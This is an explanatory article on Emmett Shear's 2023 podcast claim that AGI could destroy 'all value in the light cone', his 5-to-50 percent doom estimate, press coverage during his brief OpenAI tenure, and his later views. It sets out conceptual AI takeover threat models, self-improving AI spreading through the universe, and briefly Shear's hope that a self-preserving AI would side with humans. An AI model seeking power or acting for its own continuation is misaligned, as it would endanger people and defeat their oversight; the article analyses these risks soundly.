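# Emmett Shear's 2023 warning that AGI could destroy "all value in the light cone"

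## What Shear said on The Logan Bartlett Show in June 2023

Emmett Shear is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the video-streaming service Twitch and ran it until March 2023. In June of that year, Shear said on an investor's podcast that the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) was "not just human-level extinction" but "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone". The light cone is the whole region of space and time that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach. Shear put the probability of doom between 5 and 50 percent. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* printed the light-cone remark in November 2023, and it is remembered because the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and given the job to Shear, who kept it for about three days.

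Shear had not worked in AI research before June 2023. After Yale, he joined the first batch of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches new companies, in 2005, alongside Altman. There, he and a childhood friend, Justin Kan, built an online calendar, which they sold on eBay for $250,000. Zahn (2023), in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear*, quotes Shear describing the calendar as "repeated mistakes and failure". The pair and two other founders then strapped a camera to Kan's head and broadcast his life around the clock as Justin.tv. Henshall (2023), in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*, reports that Kan gave up after eight months, the founders turned the site into a platform for live video, and gaming grew so popular on it that they spun off a separate site, Twitch, in 2011. Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million in 2014.

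Shear stayed on as chief executive under Amazon and announced his resignation on 16 March 2023. He gave the birth of a son as his main reason, according to The Mary Sue's *OpenAI Has a New Interim CEO, and He Has an Interesting Stance*. He kept an advisory role at Twitch and returned to Y Combinator as a visiting partner, but held no post at an AI company.

Shear knew Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing long before ChatGPT, though that doesn't make him an expert. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the web forum LessWrong, has argued for years that superhuman AI will very probably kill everyone. Between 2010 and 2015 he also wrote a 660,000-word Harry Potter fan novel meant to teach rational thinking. Shear read it in instalments as it came out, and one of its Quidditch players is named after him, which Shear has described as a birthday gift. 404 Media reported this in November 2023 in *New OpenAI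 CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's charter, which Henshall quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. People don't derive this number directly from data, and two people who give the same one may have different disasters in mind. Zahn, for example, explains Shear's figure as the odds of "a massive AI-related disaster", which could include events that humanity would survive and recover from.

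Warnings that AI could cause human extinction were common in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March, two days before Shear resigned from Twitch. An open letter later that month called for a pause in large AI experiments. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them. Shear's interview came out seventeen days later. His remark was unusual because he claimed that AI could do something worse than cause human extinction.

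### The episode

The podcast's host, Logan Bartlett, invests in software companies at Redpoint Ventures. The interview, The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 69* (2023), came out on 16 June 2023 and runs 2 hours and 23 minutes. Reporters later got the date wrong. Zahn put the interview in July, and Gizmodo, writing in late November, placed it four months earlier instead of five.

Most of the conversation is about Twitch and running companies, including growth, management and remote work. The fifteenth of the seventeen chapters, "AI Concerns", runs from 1:44:45 to 2:03:28, a little under nineteen minutes or about an eighth of the episode. The next chapter, "Being a techno optimist", lasts another fourteen minutes. The YouTube video (ID ICnFtfN-sUc) is titled "Twitch Started as a Reality TV Show", so someone looking for Shear's views on AI would have had little reason to click on it. In November, Cirstea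 (2023), in *[Linkpost] OpenAI's Interim CEO's views on AI x-risk*, linked LessWrong readers directly to second 6,285, the start of the AI chapter.

The Logan Bartlett Show's page for the episode lists those chapters but has no transcript. The quotations in circulation come from journalists who transcribed parts of the recording five months later. They chose different parts and sometimes heard the same words differently.

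### The exchange in order

Shear's other remarks rest on a claim about intelligence itself. BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) summarises his fear that an AI might one day be able to design AI itself and keep improving until people had no hope of controlling it. Shear called such a system "an intrinsically very dangerous thing" because "intelligence is power." On this view, humans dominate the planet almost entirely because they are smarter than the other animals. BGR and Fox Business' *What to know about OpenAI's new interim CEO Emmett Shear* both put this passage before the rest, which fits the logic of his argument. But news articles often reorder quotations, and The Mary Sue, working from a Business Insider story, puts it after the bomb line, so we can say only that it probably came at the start of the exchange.

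The order of the conversation is more certain from that point. It comes mainly from AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*, a repost of an article from the technology site Futurism. The article follows the exchange between Shear and the host, while other outlets quote only Shear.

Shear said that Yudkowsky thinks "we're all doomed for sure". Shear then said, "I buy his doom argument. I buy the chain and the logic." But he did not agree that doom was certain. He put his own p(doom) "between 5 and 50" percent and said it had a wide "bid-ask spread", a trader's term for the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers will accept.

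Bartlett replied that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, put the same risk at about 25 to 50 percent. Bartlett added that if you talk to most AI researchers, "some preponderance" of them will name "some percentage" of their own.

Shear's reply was blunt: "That should cause you to shit your pants."

The light-cone sentence very probably came next. No single article prints the whole passage, but two partial quotations suggest the order. Fox Business quotes three lines separated by ellipses: the pants line, "It's like a universe-destroying bomb", and "This is not a figure-it-out-later thing". Gizmodo omits the pants line but quotes Shear saying that the outcome is more than human extinction. He calls it the potential destruction of all value in the light cone, not only for humans but for "any species caught in the wake of the explosion". The bomb comparison follows immediately.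 If Gizmodo's quotation is continuous, the pants line, which Fox Business puts before the bomb comparison, must come before the whole quotation. Gizmodo could have made a silent cut only after the words "light cone", where the reporter breaks off to identify the speaker. A cut there looks unlikely, since "Not just for us" continues the contrast begun by "not just human-level extinction".

The most probable order is Yudkowsky, the range, Christiano, the other researchers, the pants line, the light cone, the bomb, and finally the insistence that the problem can't wait.

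### What "that" refers to

The pants line, the most repeated sentence of the interview, starts with a pronoun, and the outlets differ on what it refers to. Fox Business puts the line directly after "between 5 and 50" and leaves out what Bartlett said in between, so a reader will naturally suppose that Shear was reacting to his own estimate. BGR describes the line as a response to "Christiano's points". In the AIPressRoom version, it directly follows Bartlett's remark about most researchers giving some percentage.

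The AIPressRoom reading is the best of these because it is the only one that reproduces what Bartlett said immediately beforehand. BGR's account agrees with it as far as it goes, since Christiano's estimate and the remark about other researchers belong to the same turn by Bartlett. On this reading, "that" refers to the fact that people who work on AI, when asked for the probability that it ends in catastrophe, commonly give a non-negligible number. Shear was telling listeners to be frightened by what people in the field believe. This claim is more modest than one resting on his own authority, and easier to check, although Bartlett's phrasing ("some preponderance", "some percentage") is so loose that it would be true whether the typical answer was 2 percent or 40 percent.

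BGR also confuses the number by giving Christiano's estimate as 22 percent. That figure comes from a written post by Christiano, not from the podcast, and covers only an AI takeover. If AIPressRoom is right, Bartlett quoted 25 to 50 percent on air. Shear's own range was 5 to 50 percent.

### How firm the wording is

Some of these lines are as well supported as press quotations can be. 404 Media and Fox Business both transcribed "between 5 and 50", and several other outlets reported the same range. The two transcriptions differ slightly. 404 Media has the spread wide "because I have a lot of uncertainty", while Fox Business has "there's a lot of uncertainty". 404 Media also puts the word "percent" in square brackets, which suggests that Shear didn't say it. The pants line appears in three places with the same words, apart from the dashes some editors used to censor it. The bomb remark appears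 in Gizmodo, Fox Business and a Bloomberg story that the South China Morning Post ran as *OpenAI's new 'super opinionated' CEO Emmett Shear*.

The light-cone sentence has much less support. Gizmodo printed it in full, while Fox Business, BGR and the South China Morning Post, all quoting from the same few minutes of conversation, left it out. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since the phrase is too odd for a reporter to have made up and the lines around it match what others heard. Still, the exact words, including "potential", depend on what one journalist heard, and outlets differed on small words elsewhere in the conversation. BGR printed "an intrinsically very dangerous thing", Fox Business printed the same phrase without "very", and Zahn has Shear describing AI as "pretty inherently dangerous", which may be a different sentence or the same one misheard.

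Shear shared part of the interview on X and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs around AI", BGR reported. BGR doesn't date the post, but Henshall links to one by Shear about existential risk. X post numbers encode the time of posting, and this one's number dates it to 16 June 2023, the day the episode came out. The two may well be the same post, in which case Shear was pointing people to these remarks months before OpenAI's board called.

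People often paraphrase Shear as calling AGI a destroyer of all value. This omits his word "potential" and turns something he said might happen into a description of what AGI does. Even the top of his probability range gave humanity an even chance of escaping. A reader who saw only his phrase "universe-destroying bomb" could arrive at the paraphrase in good faith. The paraphrase also adds the term "AGI", which Shear never uses in the fragments quoted by Gizmodo, 404 Media, Fox Business and BGR. He says "that kind of intelligence", and in BGR's account he meant an AI that designs AI and keeps getting better at it, which is much more than a machine that can do a person's job.

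## The argument behind "all value in the light cone" and "5 to 50"

Shear is not against technology in general, but he argued that AI is an exception. On the podcast he said that "upsides usually outweigh downsides, and every technology can be misused", according to NDTV's *Emmett Shear, Interim CEO Of OpenAI, Once Referred To AI As "Dangerous"*.

Shear started from the claim that intelligence is power. In 2023 an AI still needed people to improve it. But designing AI means solving problems, and Shear expected AI to become able to solve "all of the things you would need to design artificial intelligence". Such a system could improve itself quickly and without help, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. People would end up in the position relative to AI that other animals are in now relative to people.

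Much depends on whether the improvement keeps going. Shear discussed this in December 2023, in a two-part interview published by Mercury, a financial technology company. The first part, Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, records Shear's reasoning that people were smart enough to build a human-level AI, so a human-level AI should be smart enough to improve on it. Some people reply that humans are already near the top of the intelligence curve, or that each gain gets harder faster than the extra intelligence helps. Going from an IQ of 100 to 300 might be exponentially harder than going from 50 to 100. Shear answers that nobody has ever tried, and that there is no obvious reason to assume the problem gets harder or easier. That is a fair reason to be unsure, but it doesn't show that runaway improvement is likely.

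He gives a better reply in the second part, Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023). Whoever first has a human-level AI can run "a hundred thousand trained researchers in parallel" and set them to work on AI. Even if no copy got much smarter than a person, rivals would struggle to match a research staff of that size.

The comparison with animals also doesn't show that a much smarter AI would wipe people out. People hunted the dodo to extinction, but they now protect whales, and Shear told Mercury he imagined that something much smarter than people could do the same. Such an AI would be fatal only if its goals left no room for people. Yudkowsky's side of the debate addresses this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an extremely intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone wouldn't make it kind. Shear said he bought Yudkowsky's "chain and the logic",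 but he doesn't argue for the thesis himself in the published fragments of the podcast.

Shear is less certain than Yudkowsky, and the December interview gives a reason. He described Yudkowsky as a philosopher and mathematician who thinks you solve a problem by finding the one correct answer. Shear thinks of himself as an engineer, who builds a small bridge, learns why it stands, and builds a longer one. He also thought human-level AI was substantially further off than Yudkowsky did, which would leave more time to learn this way. But he conceded that Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, where "a bunch of the dynamics change" in unpredictable ways. Lessons from small systems may therefore fail when people most need them, and an upper estimate of 50 percent seems reasonable for someone who takes that possibility seriously.

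### How big the light cone is

A flash of light leaving Earth now would spread in every direction forever. Since nothing travels faster than light, nothing people do from now on can affect a place the flash never reaches.

The universe's expansion is speeding up, so the most distant galaxies recede too quickly for light leaving Earth today ever to reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that this light can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere within that distance the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5 percent of the ones we can currently observe, because we see distant galaxies by light that left them long ago.

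The sphere also shrinks, and about three galaxies become unreachable every year. In around 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will remain within reach. These estimates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that if it varies enough, the limits could be very different.

"All value in the light cone" therefore means everything good that anyone on Earth could still affect, so destroying it would be the largest loss anyone here could cause under known physics.

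An AI built on Earth could do damage on that scale if it had a goal that more matter and energy would always help with. It would have no reason to stop at one planet, and because it wouldn't need air or food, it could travel through space much more easily than people can. A pandemic that killed every human would leave other animals alive and any life around other stars unaffected. An AI that killed every human and then spread could take the planets and stars that other species live on, or would have evolved on. This would explain Shear's remark about other species.

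One of Ord's results fits the bomb image well, though he wasn't writing about hostile AI. If a civilisation expands at half the speed of light, nobody in its path can see it until it has come half the distance to them. As its speed approaches that of light, the time between first seeing it and meeting it shrinks towards zero.

The phrase is still an overstatement if read literally. Even at the speed of light, an AI would take 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies, so a species in the other half would have at least that long before it arrived. An AI travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach only about a thousandth as much matter. A species that had already spread across its own galaxy might also be able to stop it.

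Shear's contrast with "human-level extinction" adds much only if other minds exist in the reachable universe or would have evolved later, perhaps on Earth after us. Nobody knows whether either is true. Without such minds, human extinction from any cause would already lose nearly everything that the AI could destroy.

### Where the accounting comes from

The practice of measuring a disaster by the future it prevents owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, so each year of delay in getting there means fewer lives are lived. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians should focus on making this future more likely to happen at all, rather than on reaching it sooner. By Ord's figures, a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion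 of the reachable volume, so a year's delay that improved the odds of success by even that fraction would make up for the loss.

Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", referred to what is lost through delay, but later writers usually use it for what is lost by failing to expand, through extinction for example, according to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement. Shear's remark fits this later use. He doesn't mention Bostrom in the published fragments, and he may have picked up the idea anywhere, since it was common among the people he read.

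If Earth stays habitable for another billion years with about today's population, roughly 10¹⁶ people will live here, according to another EA Forum entry. It also gives Bostrom's estimates for settling other stars, which are about 10³⁵ biological humans or 10⁵⁸ digital minds.

These totals only count against AI if a life that never begins is a loss. Many philosophers deny this, because nobody exists to suffer the loss. Someone who agrees with them can still think that killing everyone alive would be terrible, but will find the argument about the light cone much less persuasive.

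### What "between 5 and 50" means

In December, Shear explained to Mercury what he meant by a bid-ask spread. He said that a transaction has a price but a commodity only has a spread, and that "your belief should follow the same pattern." He gave Mercury a slightly different range, 1 to 50 percent, for a slightly different question.

If a ticket paid one dollar in the event of AI doom, and collecting were possible, someone with Shear's spread would buy it for 5 cents or less and sell it for 50 cents or more. At 20 cents, they would neither buy nor sell. The gap shows how little they know, just as a dealer who knows little about a stock quotes a wide spread.

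Shear also compared his 5-to-50 range to a confidence interval, which isn't quite the same. In that interview he gave a 90 percent interval of four to 40 years for general AI. If it arrives in year 12, that interval was right. A range of probabilities can't be checked this way, because whether or not doom happens, the result wouldn't show if the true figure had been 5 or 50. We can still infer from the range which bets Shear would accept.

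The range also has no agreed midpoint. The ordinary average of 5 and 50 is 27.5, and the geometric mean, which splits the range by ratio instead of difference, is about 16, but Shear didn't pick either.

Suppose doom means that everyone dies. With 8 billion people alive, a 5 percent chance comes to 400 million expected deaths, and a 50 percent chance comes to 4 billion. These figures are averages, since in this simple model AGI kills either everyone or no one. Still, the lower figure is about five times the death toll of the Second World War. You can think this risk deserves serious effort without counting unborn people or the value of distant galaxies.

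The light cone matters when you compare AI with other disasters. If you count only people now alive, a disaster that kills everyone is about 1 percent worse than one that kills 99 percent of humanity and leaves 80 million people to rebuild. If you count the 10¹⁶ people who might otherwise live on Earth, it is more than a million times worse, even if no one ever leaves the planet. This makes sense of another remark that NDTV quoted from the podcast, that AI is "bad in a way that makes global warming not a problem". Shear was ranking the two, and even very bad warming would probably leave survivors and a chance to recover. He used the same ranking in an older post, where he preferred permanent Nazi rule to a coin flip on the end of all value.

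### Objections to the numbers

One complaint about p(doom) is that people use the same word for different outcomes and rarely set a deadline. The press coverage of Shear bears this out. NDTV describes his figure as the chance of AI overpowering human civilisation, which people might survive, and prints it as 2 to 50 percent. (The 2 is almost certainly a mistake, given what other outlets transcribed.)

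Christiano's p(doom) could be 20 or 50 percent, depending on the definition. He once led OpenAI's work on language model alignment, the effort to make such models do what people want. In the spring of 2023 he warned of a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" on another podcast, as Fortune (2023) reported. His written post, the source of BGR's 22 percent for a takeover, also put the chance of most or all of humanity dying at about 20 percent. The same post gave about 50 percent to the broader possibility that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The "25 to 50" that Bartlett quoted to Shear looks like a rounded mixture of these figures, though Bartlett may have had another source.

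Later in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. The median is at the bottom of Shear's range. The results give some support to his claim that what researchers believe should frighten people, but much less to the upper half of his estimate. The comparison is rough because Shear gave no deadline and didn't say exactly which outcomes his estimate covered.

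Shear's range rules out two popular positions, that doom is practically certain and that it is too unlikely to bother with, so the second complaint, that a tenfold range conveys almost no information, is overstated. If 5 percent is enough to justify a large safety effort, that decision doesn't require a more precise figure. The range is much less useful for deciding whether to build AGI at all. Suppose, to invent a number, that AGI would save a billion lives through better medicine. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5 percent risk means 400 million expected deaths, fewer than the lives saved, while a 50 percent risk means 4 billion, far more. The break-even point is 12.5 percent, which is inside Shear's range, so his estimate doesn't settle whether the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved.

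Counting the whole future removes this difficulty, because 5 percent of 10¹⁶ lives outweighs a billion lives by a factor of 500,000. But if the stakes are large enough, any probability of losing them, however small, can dominate the decision. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 10³⁵ lives has to treat a one-in-10²⁰ chance of losing them as worse than the certain death of everyone now alive, and anyone with a wild enough story could then demand all of our attention. Manheim and Sandberg argue in *The Upper Limit of Value* that physics limits how much value our decisions can create. This rules out infinite stakes, but 10³⁵ is finite and causes the same problem. The better defence for Shear is that his range starts at 5 percent. Few people think it's silly to plan for a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. The argument becomes suspicious only when it relies on enormous stakes to make up for a probability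 close to zero.

The deepest objection is to the word "value". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Shear told Segan that its original supporters accepted that AI might replace humanity, saw such an AI as "our child basically", and thought it fine for the child to turn people into raw material. On this view, the reachable universe would still be full of minds doing things they cared about, and calling that the destruction of all value would be a prejudice in favour of humans. Shear responded that e/acc and people like Yudkowsky mostly agree on the facts and differ in a value judgement, which is accurate but doesn't settle the disagreement.

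An answer would have to show that the AI's own existence would be worth little or nothing, perhaps because it felt nothing or because it filled the galaxies with something pointless. The orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent system could have goals we would hate, doesn't show this, because a creature with such goals might still have a life worth living. Shear also told Segan that Yudkowsky was "the original e/acc", who argued in 2001 for building a machine god and later realised that it would probably kill everyone. But Yudkowsky hadn't recognised the danger when he made that argument, while the e/acc supporters Shear had in mind knew about it and didn't mind.

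## How the clip spread when Shear became OpenAI's interim chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with its members. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a Washington think tank; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned.

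Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. Her text messages to him became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* quotes the exchange in which he learned who was getting the job. Murati told him that the board wanted a new chief executive that night, and wrote, "New guy is rando twitch guy." The article puts this at around 2:30 on Monday morning, but the press had named Shear by Sunday evening in California. The timestamp is therefore probably in Universal Time, which would put the exchange at about 6:30 p.m. in California on Sunday 19 November.

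Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company, which was OpenAI's biggest investor. Shear confirmed his appointment on X at 1:01 a.m., judging by the post's ID. He promised that within 30 days he would hire an independent investigator, talk to staff, investors and customers, and rebuild the management team.

Most of the staff wanted Altman instead. On Monday morning Henshall counted more than 500 signatures on a letter in which employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. NBC News' *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear has a freewheeling approach to social media* put the number at over 700 of 770 employees. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. One of the letter's complaints was that the board had replaced Murati "against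 the best interests of the company".

The two sides agreed on Altman's return on Tuesday 21 November. Murati went back to her old post. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo was on the new board that OpenAI announced. Gizmodo put Shear's time in charge at 55 hours and 32 minutes, without giving the start or end time it used. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear changed his X biography to "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI".

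### From the podcast to the press

Rowan Cheung, who writes a newsletter about AI, posted an excerpt from the 16 June podcast interview on X at 9:32 p.m. San Francisco time on Sunday, 19 November (already 20 November in New York). Shear confirmed that he had the job three and a half hours later. The excerpt was useful to reporters, who had to explain at short notice what Shear thought about AI, a field in which he had no career. They used different parts of the interview.

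| Outlet | Shear's range | "Pants" line | "Bomb" line | "Light cone" line | Date given for the interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | 5 to 50 | no | no | no | "recent" |
| AIPressRoom (from Futurism) | 5 to 50 | yes | no | no | June |
| BGR | not given | yes | no | no | June |
| Fox Business | 5 to 50 | yes | yes | no | none |
| NDTV | 2 to 50 | no | yes | no | "Recently" |
| Zahn | 5 to 50 | no | no | no | July |
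| Gizmodo | 5 to 50 | no | yes | yes | "four months ago" |

The light-cone quote hardly spread while Shear had the job, because Gizmodo's article came out only after Altman's return was settled. Anyone who read about Shear that Monday or Tuesday probably saw his probability range for doom, his remark about pants or his bomb comparison instead, unless they played the recording.

The bomb line was better suited to news because it is short and readers don't need to know any physics to understand it. The South China Morning Post put it in the summary above a story that was mostly about Shear's other posts. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *Prominent Silicon Valley Figure Who Founded Twitch* said he had compared AI to "a bomb that could destroy the universe", which is roughly what he said, allowing for translation.

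Some of the editing changed the meaning of Shear's remark, which was about researchers' estimates. BGR's headline has "it should cause you to", which makes the remark about AI itself, and the ellipses in Fox Business make it about Shear's own estimate.

404 Media published the calmest version, which included Yudkowsky's certainty, Shear's agreement with the logic, and Shear's explanation that the range was wide because he was unsure. Of the seven outlets, only NDTV included his remark about the upsides of technology. Fox Business and 404 Media both quoted Shear mostly accurately, but he would have seemed much more frightened to someone who read only Fox Business than to a reader of 404 Media.

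Calling the interview "recent" was also a little misleading, because Shear gave it in June, when he had no connection with OpenAI's management and wasn't describing a product he was about to run.

### "I'm a doomer" and the coin flip

Reporters also searched Shear's posts on X. He had written more than 10,000 in the previous year, mostly replies, and NBC News notes that they had attracted little attention until that week. The posts that spread included two about AI doom, comments on sexual fetishes, and a claim that most of a chief executive's work could be automated. *OpenAI’s new CEO once labeled himself ‘super opinionated’* (Taylor, 2023) led with a July post in which Shear compared his pay as a Microsoft intern to instalments on his soul.

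Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* took its headline from a reply Shear posted in August. Another user had called doomerism "primitive", and Shear answered that he was a doomer but "basically e/acc on literally everything except" trying to build human-level AGI. In a follow-up, he called AGI "a pit trap with spikes" on the way to progress. The headline and AIPressRoom both kept the "doomer" label but dropped the rest of the sentence, and with it Shear's point that someone can fear AGI and still want nearly every other technology to arrive faster.

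Shear also used the word "doomer" in an unusual way. In a chart he posted on 18 November, the day before his appointment, it meant someone who wants to slow down research on AI capabilities. Vice defined doomerism as the belief that a powerful enough AI could destroy humanity. Shear held both positions, but a person could think that AI is very dangerous and also that slowing it down in one country would make things worse.

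The second post was worse for his reputation. Shear wrote that he would rather have "the actual literal Nazis" rule the world forever than flip a coin "on the end of all value". None of the articles gives the post's date, though AIPressRoom's *OpenAI’s New CEO Posted Edgelord Tweets About Rape and Nazis* treats it as recent. The post came from a thread under a poll aimed at people interested in AI, which, according to AIPressRoom, asked whether they would prefer someone evil taking over the world or AI destroying all of humanity. Shear had already complained in the replies that people were "not nearly scared enough of getting paper clipped", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips.

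The poll's question is fairly easy. If AI is certain to destroy everyone, the evil ruler is the better choice as long as life under him is better than nothing. Shear made the question harder by lowering the chance of destruction to 50% and leaving a 50% chance that everything turns out fine.

Suppose a good future is worth *V*, permanent Nazi rule is worth *N*, and the end of all value is worth zero. The coin flip is then worth *V*/2 on average. Someone who goes by averages should choose Nazi rule only if *N* is more than *V*/2, which means a Nazi world is more than half as good as a good one. Hardly anyone believes that, and many people would put *N* below zero because of the suffering.

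Shear may not have been judging the options by their average value. Many people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin flip, even for a prize worth more than twice as much, and he may feel the same way about the future. Another defence is to count the value of the rest of the light cone. Suppose that other species in the universe have lives worth *A* in total, that a hostile AI would destroy them too, and that the Nazis would stay on Earth. Nazi rule is then worth *A* + *N*, while the coin flip is worth (*A* + *V*)/2, so Nazi rule is the better choice whenever *N* is greater than (*V* − *A*)/2. If the other species matter as much as we do, so that *A* equals *V*, Nazi rule needs only to be slightly better than nothing. This fits what Shear said on the podcast about other species, but no article quotes him making the argument.

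The post doesn't show that Shear would choose Nazi rule over AGI. The coin flip represents a 50 percent risk, the top of his range. At 5 percent, a simple expected-value calculation would favor Nazi rule only if a Nazi world were at least 95 percent as good as a good one.

The post also shows that Shear had a narrow idea of doom. Permanent Nazi rule would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, yet he considered it far better than the outcome he feared.

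### Reactions

VentureBeat asked whether the board had vetted Shear properly, and listed the Nazi post alongside the ones about sex without explaining the poll. On Monday afternoon it added that Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture capital backer, was publicly calling for Shear to resign. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI employees responded to the announcement of his appointment on Slack, the company's chat system, with an obscene emoji.

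These reactions are weak evidence of what people thought of his views on AI. The employees wanted Altman back and would probably have greeted any outsider the same way. VentureBeat doesn't give Khosla's reasons. Even AIPressRoom, which called the posts "edgelord" material, said of the pants line that "he's not wrong".

Vice reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and e/acc supporter, spent the weekend sharing posts that framed Altman's dismissal as a victory for "doomers" and "decels", an insult for people who want to slow AI development. The doomers lost some credibility when Altman returned. Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk himself, on sceptics who said the episode would discredit all concern about AI safety. He wrote that they said so every week, but this time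 it was "several orders of magnitude louder and more ...".

The friendliest response came from LessWrong, where Cirstea called Shear's views "surprisingly nuanced" on 20 November, including in comparison with Altman's. This was one line in a post that drew no comments, so it can't be taken as the view of the whole forum. But Cirstea pointed readers to the recording, while most other people were reacting to a sentence or two.

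### Whether the board chose Shear for his views

Gizmodo wrote that the board had "undoubtedly" chosen Shear because of his doomer perspective. 404 Media said only that the choice "makes sense" given how worried the directors were about an AI apocalypse. Vice said it was unclear whether such beliefs had affected the board's decisions.

Gizmodo's own article reports that Nat Friedman and Alex Wang had turned the job down. Friedman used to run GitHub, a Microsoft company that sells an AI coding assistant, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They would have been unlikely first choices for a board that mainly wanted someone to slow AI down. But Reuters reported that week that the board had also approached Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, who had often warned about catastrophic risks from AI. These candidates had all run technology companies.

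On his first day, Shear denied the most popular theory about Altman's firing. He wrote that he had checked before accepting the job, and that "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Bloomberg then reported that he was threatening to quit unless the board told him why it had fired Altman. Gizmodo concluded from this that he had accepted the job in complete ignorance. Shear's statement and Bloomberg's report are consistent if the directors gave him a reason on Sunday but no evidence for it.

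Later testimony supports Shear's account of why Altman lost his job. In October 2025, Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had sent to the other three directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Toner also described a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", rather than any single act, in testimony heard at the 2026 trial and reported by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Murati, who supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, called her own concerns "completely management related".

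Still, there were some worries about AI. According to Field, some of the alleged lies concerned OpenAI's safety processes. On the Sunday night, Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". Sutskever remembered executives warning the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Directors who thought that way would have wanted a chief executive who took the dangers of AGI seriously.

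That explains why they might have liked Shear, but these accounts include no testimony about why they picked him, though they do help explain the hurry. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report on a talk Murati gave that June, the board replaced her with Shear when she moved quickly to bring Altman back. The directors needed someone from outside the company that night. Shear had run a large technology company for more than a decade, had known the industry's investors since 2005, and was, in his own words, "happily avoiding full-time employment". He got the call on Sunday and accepted the same day.

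Shear's views probably helped him get the job, or at least didn't put the directors off, but the evidence falls well short of "undoubtedly". If the directors hoped he would keep Altman out, they chose the wrong person. Shear welcomed Altman's return as the path that "maximized safety", which is surprising from someone who had put the chance of doom as high as 50 percent. He may have been thinking of the alternative, in which most of OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft, out of reach of a board whose charter put humanity ahead of investors.

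## What Shear has said about AI risk since

Shear still thinks AI could kill everyone, but he has changed his mind about how to prevent it. In September 2023 he wanted AI research slowed almost to a stop. Two years later he thought a pause was unrealistic and was running a company trying to build AI that cares about people.

### Slowing down, then waiting

In his September post, Shear wrote that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, a pause would mean 0, and "we should aim for a 1-2 instead", Vice reported. That would be an 80 to 90 percent cut, though he didn't say what the scale measured or who would enforce the slowdown. In June he had praised Meta for staying away from cutting-edge models and called it "in many ways, the only company taking AI safety truly seriously".

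He also discussed the odds of doom that month in *Emmett Shear* (2023), an episode of the business podcast My First Million. The episode's full title includes "AI Doomsday Odds", and a chapter called "Is AI going to kill us all?" lasts nearly 16 minutes, but the show notes give no figure for the odds.

By 19 December, four weeks after he left OpenAI, Shear was "not that into slowing down right now". He told Mercury that AI wasn't close enough to human level yet. He thought the pause should come when it was, because only then could researchers experiment on something that resembled the dangerous system. He also hoped that a human-level AI with any sense of self-preservation would side with humans, since a smarter successor might wipe it out too.

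Shear didn't explain why he had wanted an immediate slowdown three months earlier. He had seen more of the industry by then. He had spent three days at OpenAI, and he told Mercury that he had been consulting for Anthropic before he took the OpenAI job.

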